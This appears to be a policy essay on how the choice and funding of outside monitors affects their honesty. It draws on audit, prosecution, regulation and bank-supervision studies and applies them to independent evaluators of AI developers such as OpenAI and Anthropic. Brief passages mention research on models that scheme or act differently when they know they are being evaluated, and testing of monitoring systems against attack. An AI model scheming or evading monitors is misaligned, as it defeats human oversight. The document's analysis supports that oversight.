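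*Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020), a report from the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, compares ratings paid for by issuers with ratings paid for by investors and government-sponsored ratings. It concludes that issuer payment gives the market a stronger and less biased signal, despite the possible conflict of interest. As evidence, it points out that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years.

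That evidence shows that the ratings contained information, but not that they were unbiased, because an agency could raise every rating by one step and still rank the bonds correctly. An investor choosing the safer of two bonds would lose little, but a regulator who used a fixed grade as the cutoff for safety would accept some bonds that should have failed. A monitor's findings are often used as the regulator uses ratings, to decide whether a company has done enough.

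The institute is more convincing when it compares issuer payment with the actual alternatives, because changing who pays can replace one bias with another. Investors who already own a bond may also want it rated highly, and a government may not want its own agency to downgrade a bank in a crisis.

### Factory audits and vehicle tests

Large clothing and electronics brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unpaid wages, blocked fire exits and similar violations. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the factory or its agent does. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

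Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid, a drop from about 6.5 violations per audit to 5.9. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, can't explain the gap. They also adjusted for the year, the size and training of the audit team, and whether the audit was announced.

Conditions at a factory might still have changed between audits, and nobody assigned the payer at random. Interviews suggested that brands did not choose who paid based on a factory's record, which makes this less of a worry. There were also no re-checks, so nobody knows how many violations the auditors missed when the brand paid.

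The 8% effect is much smaller than the change in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, but some of the difference may be due to how much control the audited firm had over the auditor's future work. In the factory audits, the brand nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay, so a factory could pay for an audit without having much say over the auditor's future work, whereas a Gujarati plant in the old system could hire a different auditor.

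The audit team's makeup and training mattered about as much as who paid. Teams reported 4% fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, and mixed-gender teams reported 7% more than all-male teams. Extra training also helped auditors find more violations. Having someone other than the factory pay would therefore have solved only part of the problem, and familiarity with the factory seems to have made auditors more lenient no matter who paid.

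Vehicle emissions tests are a useful comparison because drivers who want their cars to pass can choose between garages. Short and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bennett and others, who found that testers were laxer when they faced more competition. A garage that fails a car may lose the driver to a competitor, so competition raises d, even though it improves service in most markets.

The same pattern appears in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, Short and Toffel's review of studies of financial auditors, supply-chain auditors and private inspectors working under government programmes. They report that monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the firm, face more competition or can sell the firm other services. Selling other services increases V, since a monitor who upsets the client could lose a consulting contract as well as the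 next audit.

### Can reputation keep a paid monitor honest?

Auditors who depend on their clients' fees have long answered this concern by pointing to their reputations. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes how legal scholars developed this argument for financial markets. They reasoned that auditors are repeat players, and that the reputation they build over many jobs is worth more than anything they could gain by misrepresenting a single client. In the model, this means S is large compared with V.

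The reputation argument is reasonable, but it holds only if people can find out afterwards that the auditor failed, no single client is too important, and the auditor expects to stay in business long enough for its reputation to matter. Langenbucher collects objections from scholars who doubt that these conditions usually hold. A partner in an audit firm may depend on one large client even when the firm as a whole does not. Consulting fees add to the temptation to go easy on a client. Reputation can also lose value during a market boom, when investors pay less attention to warnings.

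Reputation works better when the law requires the company to get the auditor's approval. The auditor can then stop a wrongdoing client by refusing to sign, and the client can't go without an audit. But the client can still look for a more accommodating auditor, as plants in Gujarat did.

Gujarat also offers some evidence on reputation. In a companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo and colleagues measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen themselves. Fifteen reported less pollution, on average, than the re-checks found. But the firms varied widely, and a few were close to accurate. How did those few stay in business when most clients wanted a clean report?

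More accurate auditors seem to have earned more than their competitors. An auditor three-quarters of the way up the accuracy ranking received about 12% more per audit than one a quarter of the way up. Plants that hired the more accurate auditor also faced 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders or power cuts. The researchers' best explanation is that cleaner plants hired trusted auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. For those auditors, honest reporting may have brought in work instead of losing it, which would make d negative.

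With only 17 auditors, the difference in audit fees could easily be chance. Reputation is still a plausible explanation, because the head of the regulator said it knew the good auditors from the bad ones. An honest auditor could make a living as long as some plants were clean and the regulator recognised good work. But auditors in the same market wrote the false reports that led to the trial, so reputation protected a few good auditors but did not make all auditors honest.

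Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation should work better in markets with only a few auditors, where each has more to lose. But they add that in recent American history, even very concentrated markets have not reliably produced good reports without regulatory oversight.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies covered evaluators of AI developers, many of whom work for research organisations with a mission to make AI safer, so the sizes of the effects don't transfer. The effects probably run in the same direction for these evaluators, because those with a mission still need funding and access. The mission may even strengthen the temptation to stay on good terms with the developer, since evaluators can tell themselves that they will do more good by remaining inside the company.

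An auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant as a client could look for work at hundreds of others. An evaluator has only a handful of AI developers to study, so V is large even without payment, as in Transluce's pilot at OpenAI.

Accenture, by contrast, is a large consulting firm with many other clients, so its overall reputation should count for a good deal. But the people working with Anthropic may have much more to lose from a quarrel than the rest of the firm does. Accenture also sells companies help with using AI, which resembles the sale of other services that Short and Toffel found makes monitors more lenient.

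The small number of evaluators has mixed effects. A developer who dropped a respected evaluator after a critical report would struggle to find an equally credible replacement, and outsiders would probably notice. This should reduce d, just as a shortage of garages makes it harder for a driver to shop around. But an AI developer can also respond to a bad report by inviting fewer people or narrowing their access, whereas a plant in Gujarat risked closure if it had no audit. An evaluator can therefore fear losing its place even if it has no competitors.

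An AI evaluator's findings are also hard to re-check. In Gujarat, a second team could return a few days later, sample the same chimney and compare the result with a numerical limit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audit systems in fields such as finance, health and environmental protection. Nearly all had specific standards, and every one gave auditors some way to obtain confidential information. Outside examiners of AI have often lacked that access, and they have less clear standards for judging what they find. If experts can't agree on what counts as a safe result, it's hard to prove that an evaluator was too generous.

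Some AI findings should be easier to repeat than a pollution reading, because a saved copy of a model stays the same while a factory's emissions change from day to day. A second team could run the same tests on the saved copy. It would have more trouble repeating a conversation with an engineer or reconstructing how a monitoring system worked three months earlier. The team would also need the developer's permission, unless the original agreement had already granted it. At present, then, a developer has considerable control over q as well as d.

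Bias is also harder to detect when there are few reports. The Gujarat researchers had more than 13,000 readings from auditors, enough to show a bias that no single reading could have proved. An AI evaluator may publish a few reports a year, each about a different system. If a serious problem later comes to light, the evaluator can say it missed the problem, and this will often be true. Outsiders can't easily tell a concealed finding from a missed one, so the threat to the evaluator's reputation is weaker.

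Evaluators have nevertheless been willing to upset their hosts, as METR did with its November report on Anthropic and Apollo did in its public dispute with OpenAI. These cases count against the idea that evaluators simply protect their future work, but they are weaker evidence about private findings, because the disagreements or conclusions involved were public. To learn whether evaluators soften their private findings, someone would have to repeat their checks, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

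## Who should choose the monitor?

In the Gujarat trial, plants lost the power to choose their auditors, and the auditors became far more honest. US prosecutors, by contrast, began letting companies nominate their own monitors after a prosecutor's choice of monitor caused a scandal.

### The Ashcroft appointment

In 2007 Chris Christie, the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, was investigating the medical device maker Zimmer for paying kickbacks to doctors. He appointed a firm headed by John Ashcroft, a former US Attorney General he had worked under, to monitor the company. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Reimagining Corporate Monitorships*, by the business school professor Todd Haugh and the compliance adviser Hui Chen, recounts that no other firm could bid. Neither a judge nor the public reviewed whether Ashcroft's firm knew how to monitor a health care company.

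The firm charged $750,000 a month, plus $250,000 a month for expenses that included private flights. It billed $7.5 million in the first five months, and each request for payment had a single line for services. The final cost was between $28 million and $52 million. One of Zimmer's lawyers wrote that the company had to pay with "no questions asked", and a company facing prosecution had little power to object. At Congress's first hearing on corporate monitors, in March 2008, one member compared the firm's bill to a ransom note.

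Haugh and Chen say it is hard to know whether the monitorship improved Zimmer's conduct. They have some reason to doubt that it did, because Zimmer had another monitor a few years later for bribing foreign officials, and yet another after it broke the resulting agreement.

### What the new rules fixed

The Justice Department issued new rules on 7 March 2008, four days before the hearing. Its Criminal Division's current procedure developed from those rules, and most of the steps correspond to something that went wrong at Zimmer.

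| Step today | Problem at Zimmer |
|---|---|
| The company proposes three to five candidates and says which it prefers | The prosecutor picked his former boss |
| Prosecutors interview the candidates and can ask for other names | Nobody compared the firm with competitors |
| A standing committee reviews the prosecutors' choice | One office made the decision alone |
| The Deputy Attorney General's office gives final approval | No senior official had to approve the choice |

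Letting companies nominate their monitors created a new risk that the monitor would feel indebted to the company. The conflict-of-interest rules on a monitor's past and future work for the company are mainly meant to prevent this. In 2008 a company had to wait only one year before hiring its former monitor, and the department has since lengthened the wait.

Critics doubt this is enough. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Interview with Neil Getnick, Getnick Law, New York, New York* (2024), Getnick, who has served as a monitor, calls the process "a race to the bottom". He thinks companies reward the candidate least likely to do the job well. Prosecutors can reject an unqualified candidate, but rejecting a qualified one for being too agreeable is much harder.

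On the other hand, a company has some reason to nominate a person prosecutors already trust, since that trust may help the company be released from the agreement. Nobody has measured which motive is stronger. As Haugh and Chen point out, the Justice Department has no consistent way to judge whether a monitor succeeded, so it can't compare monitors chosen by different methods.

Some defence lawyers want companies to have more choice. Ring and Cvercko (2017), in *The Compliance Monitor Dilemma*, suggest that a company negotiate the option to pick a new monitor after a fixed period, even if the company isn't yet ready to be released from monitoring. They want to stop monitors from prolonging the work. Prolonging the work is a real problem, but a company could use the same option to get rid of a monitor for being strict. It would be safer to end every monitor's term on a fixed date and let prosecutors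 decide whether to renew it.

### The Boeing dispute

The Justice Department tried a different method with Boeing. In July 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty to a fraud charge over the 737 Max, which had crashed twice, killing 346 people. It also agreed to a monitor for three years. This time the department would advertise publicly for candidates and choose one itself, after hearing Boeing's views. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Haugh and Chen call the public advertisement a step in the right direction.

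Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea agreement in December 2024 over its terms for the monitor. The agreement required the department to choose the monitor in keeping with its commitment to diversity and inclusion, and O'Connor thought only competence should count. He also objected that the court would have almost no role, since the department would choose the monitor and the monitor would report to the department.

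Boeing ended up with less oversight after O'Connor's decision. In May 2025, under a new administration, the department gave up the guilty plea and reached a non-prosecution agreement under which Boeing would hire a compliance consultant instead of having a monitor. O'Connor wrote that this did not secure enough accountability to protect the flying public, but he concluded that he had to let the department drop the case and dismissed it in November 2025.

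The dispute over who would choose the monitor was probably not the only reason Boeing avoided one, because the new administration was imposing fewer monitors in general. But the rejection of the plea deal gave both sides a chance to renegotiate. The judge had wanted a more independent monitor, but the two sides replaced the monitor with a consultant whose client is Boeing.

### Two orders on Facebook

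The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, twice ordered outside privacy assessments of Facebook, which allows a rare before-and-after comparison.

The first order, from 2012, settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. It required Facebook to have an independent professional report every two years, for 20 years, on whether its privacy programme worked. Facebook chose and paid the accounting firm PwC, though FTC staff had to approve the choice.

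In 2017 PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively throughout the two years to that February. But in December 2015 *The Guardian* had reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data that an app developer had collected from Facebook profiles and passed on. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected.

PwC's clean report doesn't prove that it hid anything to please a client, because an assessor who mostly checks whether a company follows its own written procedures can miss what happens to data after it leaves the company. The FTC evidently saw this as part of the problem. Its second order, announced in 2019 with a $5 billion penalty, requires the assessor to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently instead of relying mainly on what managers say. It also forbids Facebook from misleading the assessor, and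 it lets the FTC remove the assessor as well as approve the appointment.

The power to remove an assessor matters because an assessor who looks independent when appointed can later become too comfortable with the firm. Under the 2012 order, the FTC approved PwC before PwC had written any assessments.

The new assessor was more critical. In 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme, and the agency used those findings to seek tighter restrictions. Facebook's parent company, Meta, contested them. The improvement can't be credited to the method of appointment alone, because the second order also changed the tests and the rules the company had to follow. But it didn't depend on changing who paid, since Facebook paid the assessor under both orders.

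### Open competition for police monitors

Police monitors are usually chosen more openly than corporate ones. In 2021 the Justice Department recommended that every future decree require a public call for proposals and that applicants' proposals be made public. It also recommended that residents be able to question the finalists and send comments to the judge before the appointment. A company, by contrast, normally gives its list of candidates only to prosecutors.

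Even so, the department heard complaints that police monitoring was becoming a "cottage industry" closed to outsiders. Experience is an advantage, so people who have already been monitors tend to be appointed again. They may be the best candidates, but a small group of repeat monitors can also come to share the same assumptions and avoid criticising each other's work.

The department's main answer was to bar lead monitors from serving on another monitoring team at the same time. Specialists can still work on several teams, because cities would otherwise lose access to scarce expertise. The department also wanted to encourage universities and non-profits to take part. These seem like reasonable compromises, though a lead monitor can still move from one city to the next.

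### OpenAI's choice of evaluators

No prosecutor, judge or regulator had to approve the evaluators now working at AI developers. OpenAI chose the four organisations in its pilot, and had worked with at least two of them before. Apollo Research had helped it test training meant to prevent scheming and study how models behave when they know they are being evaluated. METR had recently tested how well OpenAI's monitoring systems withstood attack.

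That familiarity may cause problems, as it did in the factory audits. But it also saves time, and only a few organisations have the skills for this work.

OpenAI's choices so far don't fit Getnick's warning about a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz criticises the pilot's terms but calls the four organisations good picks, and Apollo was soon arguing with OpenAI in public. A developer that volunteers for an evaluation wants to persuade people, and it can't do that with an evaluator nobody respects. The cleaner plants in Gujarat may have hired accurate auditors for the same reason.

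This incentive could weaken if governments make evaluations compulsory. A developer that hires an evaluator only because the law requires it might look for the most lenient one that meets the rules. So developers' good choices during a voluntary pilot are not strong evidence that they should keep choosing evaluators once the law requires them.

#### Approving individual staff

OpenAI also influences which individuals are selected. Under the terms that Transluce published, each staff member who will work inside OpenAI needs its approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.

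All three are good reasons to screen people. Someone working on site may see unreleased models or details of how OpenAI trains them, which would be valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. An evaluator with a financial interest in a rival might also be unfair to OpenAI.

A developer could accept an organisation with a reputation for toughness and then veto its toughest member. Security would be a convenient excuse because the developer could say the details were secret. The veto could also exclude someone without OpenAI ever using it, since an organisation that expects an objection may not nominate them.

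Transluce has promised to publish which requests for access OpenAI approves or declines, but has not promised to do the same for OpenAI's decisions about staff. A developer could reasonably keep the power to approve an evaluator's staff if it could reject people only on a short list of permitted grounds, had to give its reasons to someone independent, and let the evaluator publish the number of people it rejected. Better still, another body could do the security checks. The developer would then only need to ask about conflicts of interest, which outsiders can judge more easily.

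### Staff who change sides

A monitor's staff may also hope to work for the company they are examining. Cooling-off periods are meant to address this by making people wait before moving between the two. OpenAI's announcement of its pilot lists "conflict disclosures & cool off periods" among the pilot's protocols.

A developer that hosts evaluators has an obvious interest in making them wait before they join a rival, because this protects its secrets. Outsiders should care more about a waiting period before evaluators can join the host itself, which protects the evaluation by making a job there less useful as a reward.

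People already move often between evaluators, governments and developers. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn had come from Apollo, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, according to the letter by Korbak and colleagues. So do the people who receive evaluators' findings. Transluce's unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. The foundation has appointed Paul Christiano to that committee. He has worked at the US government's centre for AI standards and founded the research group in which METR began.

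These moves mean that many evaluators are judging former colleagues or possible future employers. The moves aren't evidence of bad faith, and a person who has built AI systems will probably be better at examining them. Christiano's background, for example, makes him unusually able to understand a technical report.

The field's own rules deal with this only in part. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that its check on employment asks only whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the same time as the evaluation. It doesn't ask about a job that ended last month or an offer that starts next month. He gives three examples:

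- One evaluator in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded that nobody worked for the company at the same time.
- A researcher left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to its risk report covering OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job.
- A consultant who had advised OpenAI on AI persuasion later helped write a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

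In the first case, Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR did tell readers about the talks, even though the form did not require it. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. That is honest, but readers still have to guess how much a conflict affected the findings.

Bak-Coleman compares AEF-1 with the rules for scientists. The journal *PNAS*, for instance, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. He is right that AEF-1 should ask about the recent past, as prosecutors do when they choose a company monitor. Evaluators could answer with very little effort.

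Excluding everyone with recent ties would have a much greater downside. Modern AI companies are young and the pool of experts is small, so a four-year ban could remove many of the people who best understand the systems. American heart associations have a more flexible rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. Panellists with ties to a relevant company or its competitor can discuss the affected recommendations but can't vote on them. An AI evaluator could similarly let a former employee explain how the developer works while colleagues without such ties write the conclusions.

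Letting someone evaluate a company while discussing a job there is harder to justify. US law already bars federal officials from working on matters that affect an employer they are negotiating a job with. Evaluators could adopt the same rule without losing anyone's expertise for long, since the person could return to the work if the talks ended. They would also need a waiting period after the report comes out, so that people couldn't avoid the rule by delaying job talks until then.

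### Other ways to choose

Getnick would reverse the order of selection used for company monitors. The government would list three candidates, and the company would choose the one it could work with best. He says this worked well in New York City in the 1990s, when officials were trying to remove organised crime from several industries. (Getnick was a monitor in that period, so he isn't a neutral witness.)

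This would stop a company from leaving out everyone it feared, while still letting it avoid a person it could not work with. But whoever draws up the list needs technical knowledge and must resist pressure to favour friends. Christie's choice of Ashcroft shows that public officials can have conflicts of interest too. The list should therefore be open to applications, and whoever keeps it should publish the reasons for including or rejecting an organisation. Haugh and Chen propose a federal Office of Monitorships that would set standards and collect lessons from each case. Such an office could keep the list, but they don't expect the current government to create it.

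Random assignment would do more to keep an evaluator's last report from affecting its chance of being hired again. Even a small pool would be enough. If four evaluators are qualified to examine a developer and a lottery chooses one each year, each has a 25% chance of selection next year, whether its last report was favorable or critical.

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, AI evaluators are not interchangeable. Goodfire's specialists in the inner workings of models, for example, would be an odd choice to inspect a company's security controls. A lottery would have to pick among evaluators with the right skills, and for some subjects there may be only one. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works, so changing them every year would waste much of that knowledge. A lottery might be more useful for choosing who re-checks part of an evaluation, because that job is shorter and benefits from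 a new perspective. Any lottery would also need a rule that the developer can't reject the evaluator selected, which no voluntary arrangement can guarantee.

The easiest change now would be to let developers keep proposing evaluators but give someone outside management the power to reject them. For OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could do this at first, since it already hears disputes about the pilot. The committee would be a weaker check than a government agency, because it belongs to the foundation that oversees the company. It should also be able to ask for other candidates, as prosecutors can, and OpenAI should need its approval to remove an evaluator or reject a member of the evaluator's staff. Otherwise OpenAI could publicly accept a demanding evaluator and then replace the evaluator's staff one at a time.

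## Can a company's money fund a monitor without buying influence?

A developer might still pay for an evaluation even if someone outside management could veto its choice of evaluator. Some evaluators refuse payment, but they still need things that only the developer can provide. Some regulators, meanwhile, have been funded for generations by the firms they supervise.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

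According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline payment. Payment never depends on the results, which rules out a bonus for a clean report, but OpenAI can still give the next contract to another assessor.

METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded by donations and a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It now refuses donations from employees of the leading developers. In an earlier forum post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it was open to such donations as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding.

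Transluce's looser *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows it to take money from developers and their staff, including fees for evaluations, as long as it discloses the funding and no funder gains editorial control. In 2025, 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves and had not done any paid evaluations when it last updated the policy.

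Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI for its current pilot, but people who work for AI developers supplied more than a third of its income the year before. Some of them may have given because they want tough evaluations, but AI companies usually pay staff partly in shares, so many of these donors probably also gain when their employer does well. Employees of OpenAI's main rival also gave Transluce more than five times as much as OpenAI's own employees did, so a critical report on OpenAI could look partisan even if it were accurate.

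Anthropic's payments to Accenture are the clearest case of a developer paying its evaluator. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole probably passes that test. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion over five years went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. The share would be far larger for Faculty, the much smaller business that does the work.

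Evaluators have not asked for a ban on fees. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on how developers should host evaluators. The signatories ask that no developer own or govern its evaluator, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment or other reward depend on the findings. Accenture's consulting work on AI might conflict with the condition about other business.

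### What an unpaid evaluator still needs

During its pilot, Transluce relies on OpenAI for computing power, devices and a place to work. Its staff can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR gets what it calls "significant free tokens" from several developers. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and bill model use. METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer that withdrew them over an evaluation it disliked could also slow down METR's other work. Barnes named free access as one of METR's conflicting incentives.

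A donor could replace some of this help, because anyone can pay to use a model that is already on sale. But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI also gave it a "railfree" version of the model and access to its raw chain of thought, neither of which OpenAI sells to ordinary customers. A better source of funding would not be enough to get an evaluator this kind of access. The evaluator would also need an enforceable right to it.

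Developers also make independent evaluation more expensive, without meaning to, when they raise their researchers' salaries. METR hires people who might otherwise work for AI companies, and Barnes wrote that rising pay at those companies made it harder to recruit. An evaluator that refuses developers' money therefore needs donors willing to fund rising salaries.

The hope of being invited back could also influence a monitor. Transluce expects the pilot to help it build a larger programme of placing evaluators inside developers, and OpenAI has agreed only in outline to the next assessment. The open letter's ban on rewards for favourable findings, read literally, would cover a developer inviting a monitor back because its last report was favourable, but nobody outside the company could prove that was the reason.

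Donors can have conflicts of interest too. Bak-Coleman imagines an investor who buys shares in an AI company and whose charity also funds the organisation that evaluates it. He points out that the checklist for AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, has no item that would specifically detect this. Evaluators could easily fix this by asking their large donors whether they hold stakes in the companies being evaluated and publishing the answers.

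### The offer for Goodfire

A developer can offer to buy an evaluator for far more than it would pay in fees. In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were investigating the Hugging Face incident, Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with the startup Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that they considered buying it.

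The Information's companion piece, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, reports that the talks were about a possible acquisition or partnership. Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays the report that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable in another way.

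The possibility of a new offer could easily be worth more than any fee. If a favorable report raised the chance of a $5 billion purchase by one percentage point, it would be worth up to $50 million to Goodfire's owners, probably more than they would earn from assessing OpenAI. The real temptation is smaller, because the owners would gain only from a price above their own valuation, and since they turned down $5 billion, they presumably think the company is worth about that much.

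The open letter says developers should not own their evaluators, but it doesn't mention a developer buying an evaluator after the report. A developer could promise not to buy or invest in an evaluator for two years after the evaluator's last report, much as companies promise not to employ their former monitors.

Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025. AEF-1 forbids the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. It doesn't forbid a competitor from doing so, but Goodfire would have to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds. There is no sign that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If the stake did cause a problem, Goodfire would more likely be too harsh on OpenAI or leak its secrets than be too lenient.

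### Do banks pay their supervisors?

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that bank supervision depends on a condition missing from Anthropic's plan: "The bank does not pay the supervisor". They argue that a bank that did pay could stop paying when it disagreed with the supervisor.

The fees that American national banks pay their supervisor don't buy them influence over it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gets almost all its money from the banks it supervises and none from Congress's annual budget. It bills each bank twice a year, mainly according to the bank's size, and adds a surcharge for banks in poor condition. The OCC sets the rates, and a bank that dislikes an examiner's findings can't withhold payment.

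Rosenbacke and colleagues come close to conceding this later in the same paper, where they write that bank supervisors are paid by the state or through a levy. A levy on banks still comes from the banks. They also praise NASA, which has a separate team check any software that could endanger astronauts. NASA funds both the team that writes the software and the team that checks it, but it gives the checkers their own managers and budget. In both cases the money comes from the organisation under scrutiny, but the people whose work is being examined can't withdraw it.

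The worry that a company's money could buy influence over its monitor is a good one, because Anthropic could decide not to renew Accenture's contract. A national bank can't end its supervision by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) that way.

#### The supervisor that banks could leave

A bank can, however, change supervisors. If it gives up its national charter for a state one, its fees go to a state agency instead of the OCC. Until 2011 it could also leave the OCC by becoming a thrift, a savings bank that specialises in home loans. A separate agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), supervised thrifts and was funded by their fees.

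In March 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, moved from the OCC to the OTS, which then collected its fees. Washington Mutual paid the OTS more than any other firm, supplying between 12% and 15% of its fee income in the years before the financial crisis. OTS examiners repeatedly criticised the bank's mortgage lending, but the agency mostly accepted management's promises to improve and took no enforcement action over the safety of that lending until 2008. In an email that Senate investigators later published, the head of the OTS called Washington Mutual's chief executive his "largest constituent". The bank collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history at the time.

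Fees were probably only part of the explanation. The leaders of the OTS also believed in light regulation, and in 2003 its director posed for photographers with a chainsaw beside a stack of banking rules. The OCC was also funded by fees, and some of its banks got into serious trouble too. We can't know what would have happened before 2008 if Washington Mutual had been unable to leave its supervisor.

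The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, is also funded by charges to banks. But it stands to lose a great deal from being too lenient, because it has to pay depositors when a bank fails. A bank also couldn't escape the FDIC's premiums by becoming a thrift. In 2008 the FDIC pushed for a lower safety rating for Washington Mutual, while the OTS resisted.

Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in a 2010 law and gave most of its work to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The law also made it harder for a bank to switch supervisors while under a serious enforcement order. But Congress let the OCC keep charging banks fees, which suggests that it saw banks' ability to choose their supervisor as a bigger problem than the fees.

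An AI developer today has more freedom over who monitors it than Countrywide had. Countrywide could choose only among government agencies, all of which had legal powers over it, whereas a developer can choose among private evaluators, or have no evaluation if no law or contract requires one.

### Who pays the overseers of auditors?

In financial auditing, a company pays an audit firm to examine its accounts, and an oversight board, which is funded differently, inspects the audit firm's work.

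Before 2002, American accountants largely paid for their own oversight. The Public Oversight Board, which monitored audit firms, depended on money from the accountants' professional body. In 2000 the board planned special reviews of whether the largest firms followed the rules on independence from their clients, but the professional body refused to pay for them.

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 and gave it a more secure income. The board draws up a budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, must approve. It then divides most of the cost among publicly traded companies, broadly in proportion to their market value, and since 2011 it has also charged securities brokers. A company can't lower its bill by hiring a friendlier auditor, and it can't easily refuse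 to pay, because auditors aren't allowed to give a clean opinion to a company that is behind on the fee.

Companies still pay the firms that audit them. The 2002 law moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors, and it banned auditors from selling clients many kinds of consulting. But an auditor that upsets a client can still lose the account. In the earlier model, the board's inspections raise *q*, the chance that someone discovers a bad audit, more than they lower *d*, the added chance of losing future work.

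A similar levy on AI developers could pay for a body that re-checks evaluators' work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Developers could still pay the evaluators directly. This would cost less than funding every evaluation from a levy, because the new body would need to repeat only a sample of the work. However, it would need to see the evaluators' notes and test results, so evaluators' confidentiality agreements with developers would have to allow that.

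Companies can't refuse to pay a levy set by law, but lawmakers can end it, and companies can lobby them to do so. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the audit board and moved its duties to the SEC. The Senate dropped that part.

### Seven ways to fund an AI evaluator

The designs below differ mainly in who decides how much money there is and who can cut it off.

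| Design | Who sets the amount | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee that the developer can't cancel | Developer and evaluator | Developer, once the contract ends |
| Escrow | Developer and evaluator | A neutral holder, but only on agreed grounds |
| Irrevocable trust | Developer, each time it contributes | Trustees; the developer can decline to add more |
| Pooled industry fund | Members, by formula or by vote | Any member that is free to leave |
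| Levy set by law | Regulator, within limits set by law | Lawmakers |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors |
| Public money | Lawmakers | Lawmakers or the responsible ministry |

#### Fixed fees and escrow

A developer that pays its evaluator directly could at least commit to the whole sum in advance. Suppose an evaluator earns $3.2 million over two years, in eight quarterly payments of $400,000, and publishes a critical report after six months. If the developer can cancel the contract, the evaluator could lose the remaining six payments, or $2.4 million, whereas it would risk only the renewal if the developer couldn't cancel.

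A fixed budget has to be large enough, and underfunding was one of the problems in Gujarat. It also has to allow for surprises, because an evaluator that finds something alarming in the final month will need more time and shouldn't have to ask the developer for the money. The contract could set aside a reserve that someone else, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, can release.

Even a contract that forbids cancellation doesn't guarantee that the developer will pay on time. An evaluator with a few dozen staff would be reluctant to sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, especially one whose models it still needs to study. Escrow solves this because the developer gives the money upfront to a neutral third party, which pays the evaluator on a schedule. Cities similarly pay police monitors through a court account.

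The conditions for releasing the money matter most. If whoever holds the money needs the developer to confirm that the work was satisfactory, the developer can again block payment. It would be better for the holder to pay on fixed dates unless an independent arbitrator finds that the evaluator has broken the contract. This would add almost nothing to the fee the developer already expects to pay, so a refusal would suggest that the developer wants influence over the evaluator.

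#### An irrevocable trust

Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram, through an irrevocable trust. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. It can't take its contributions back if the board overrules it.

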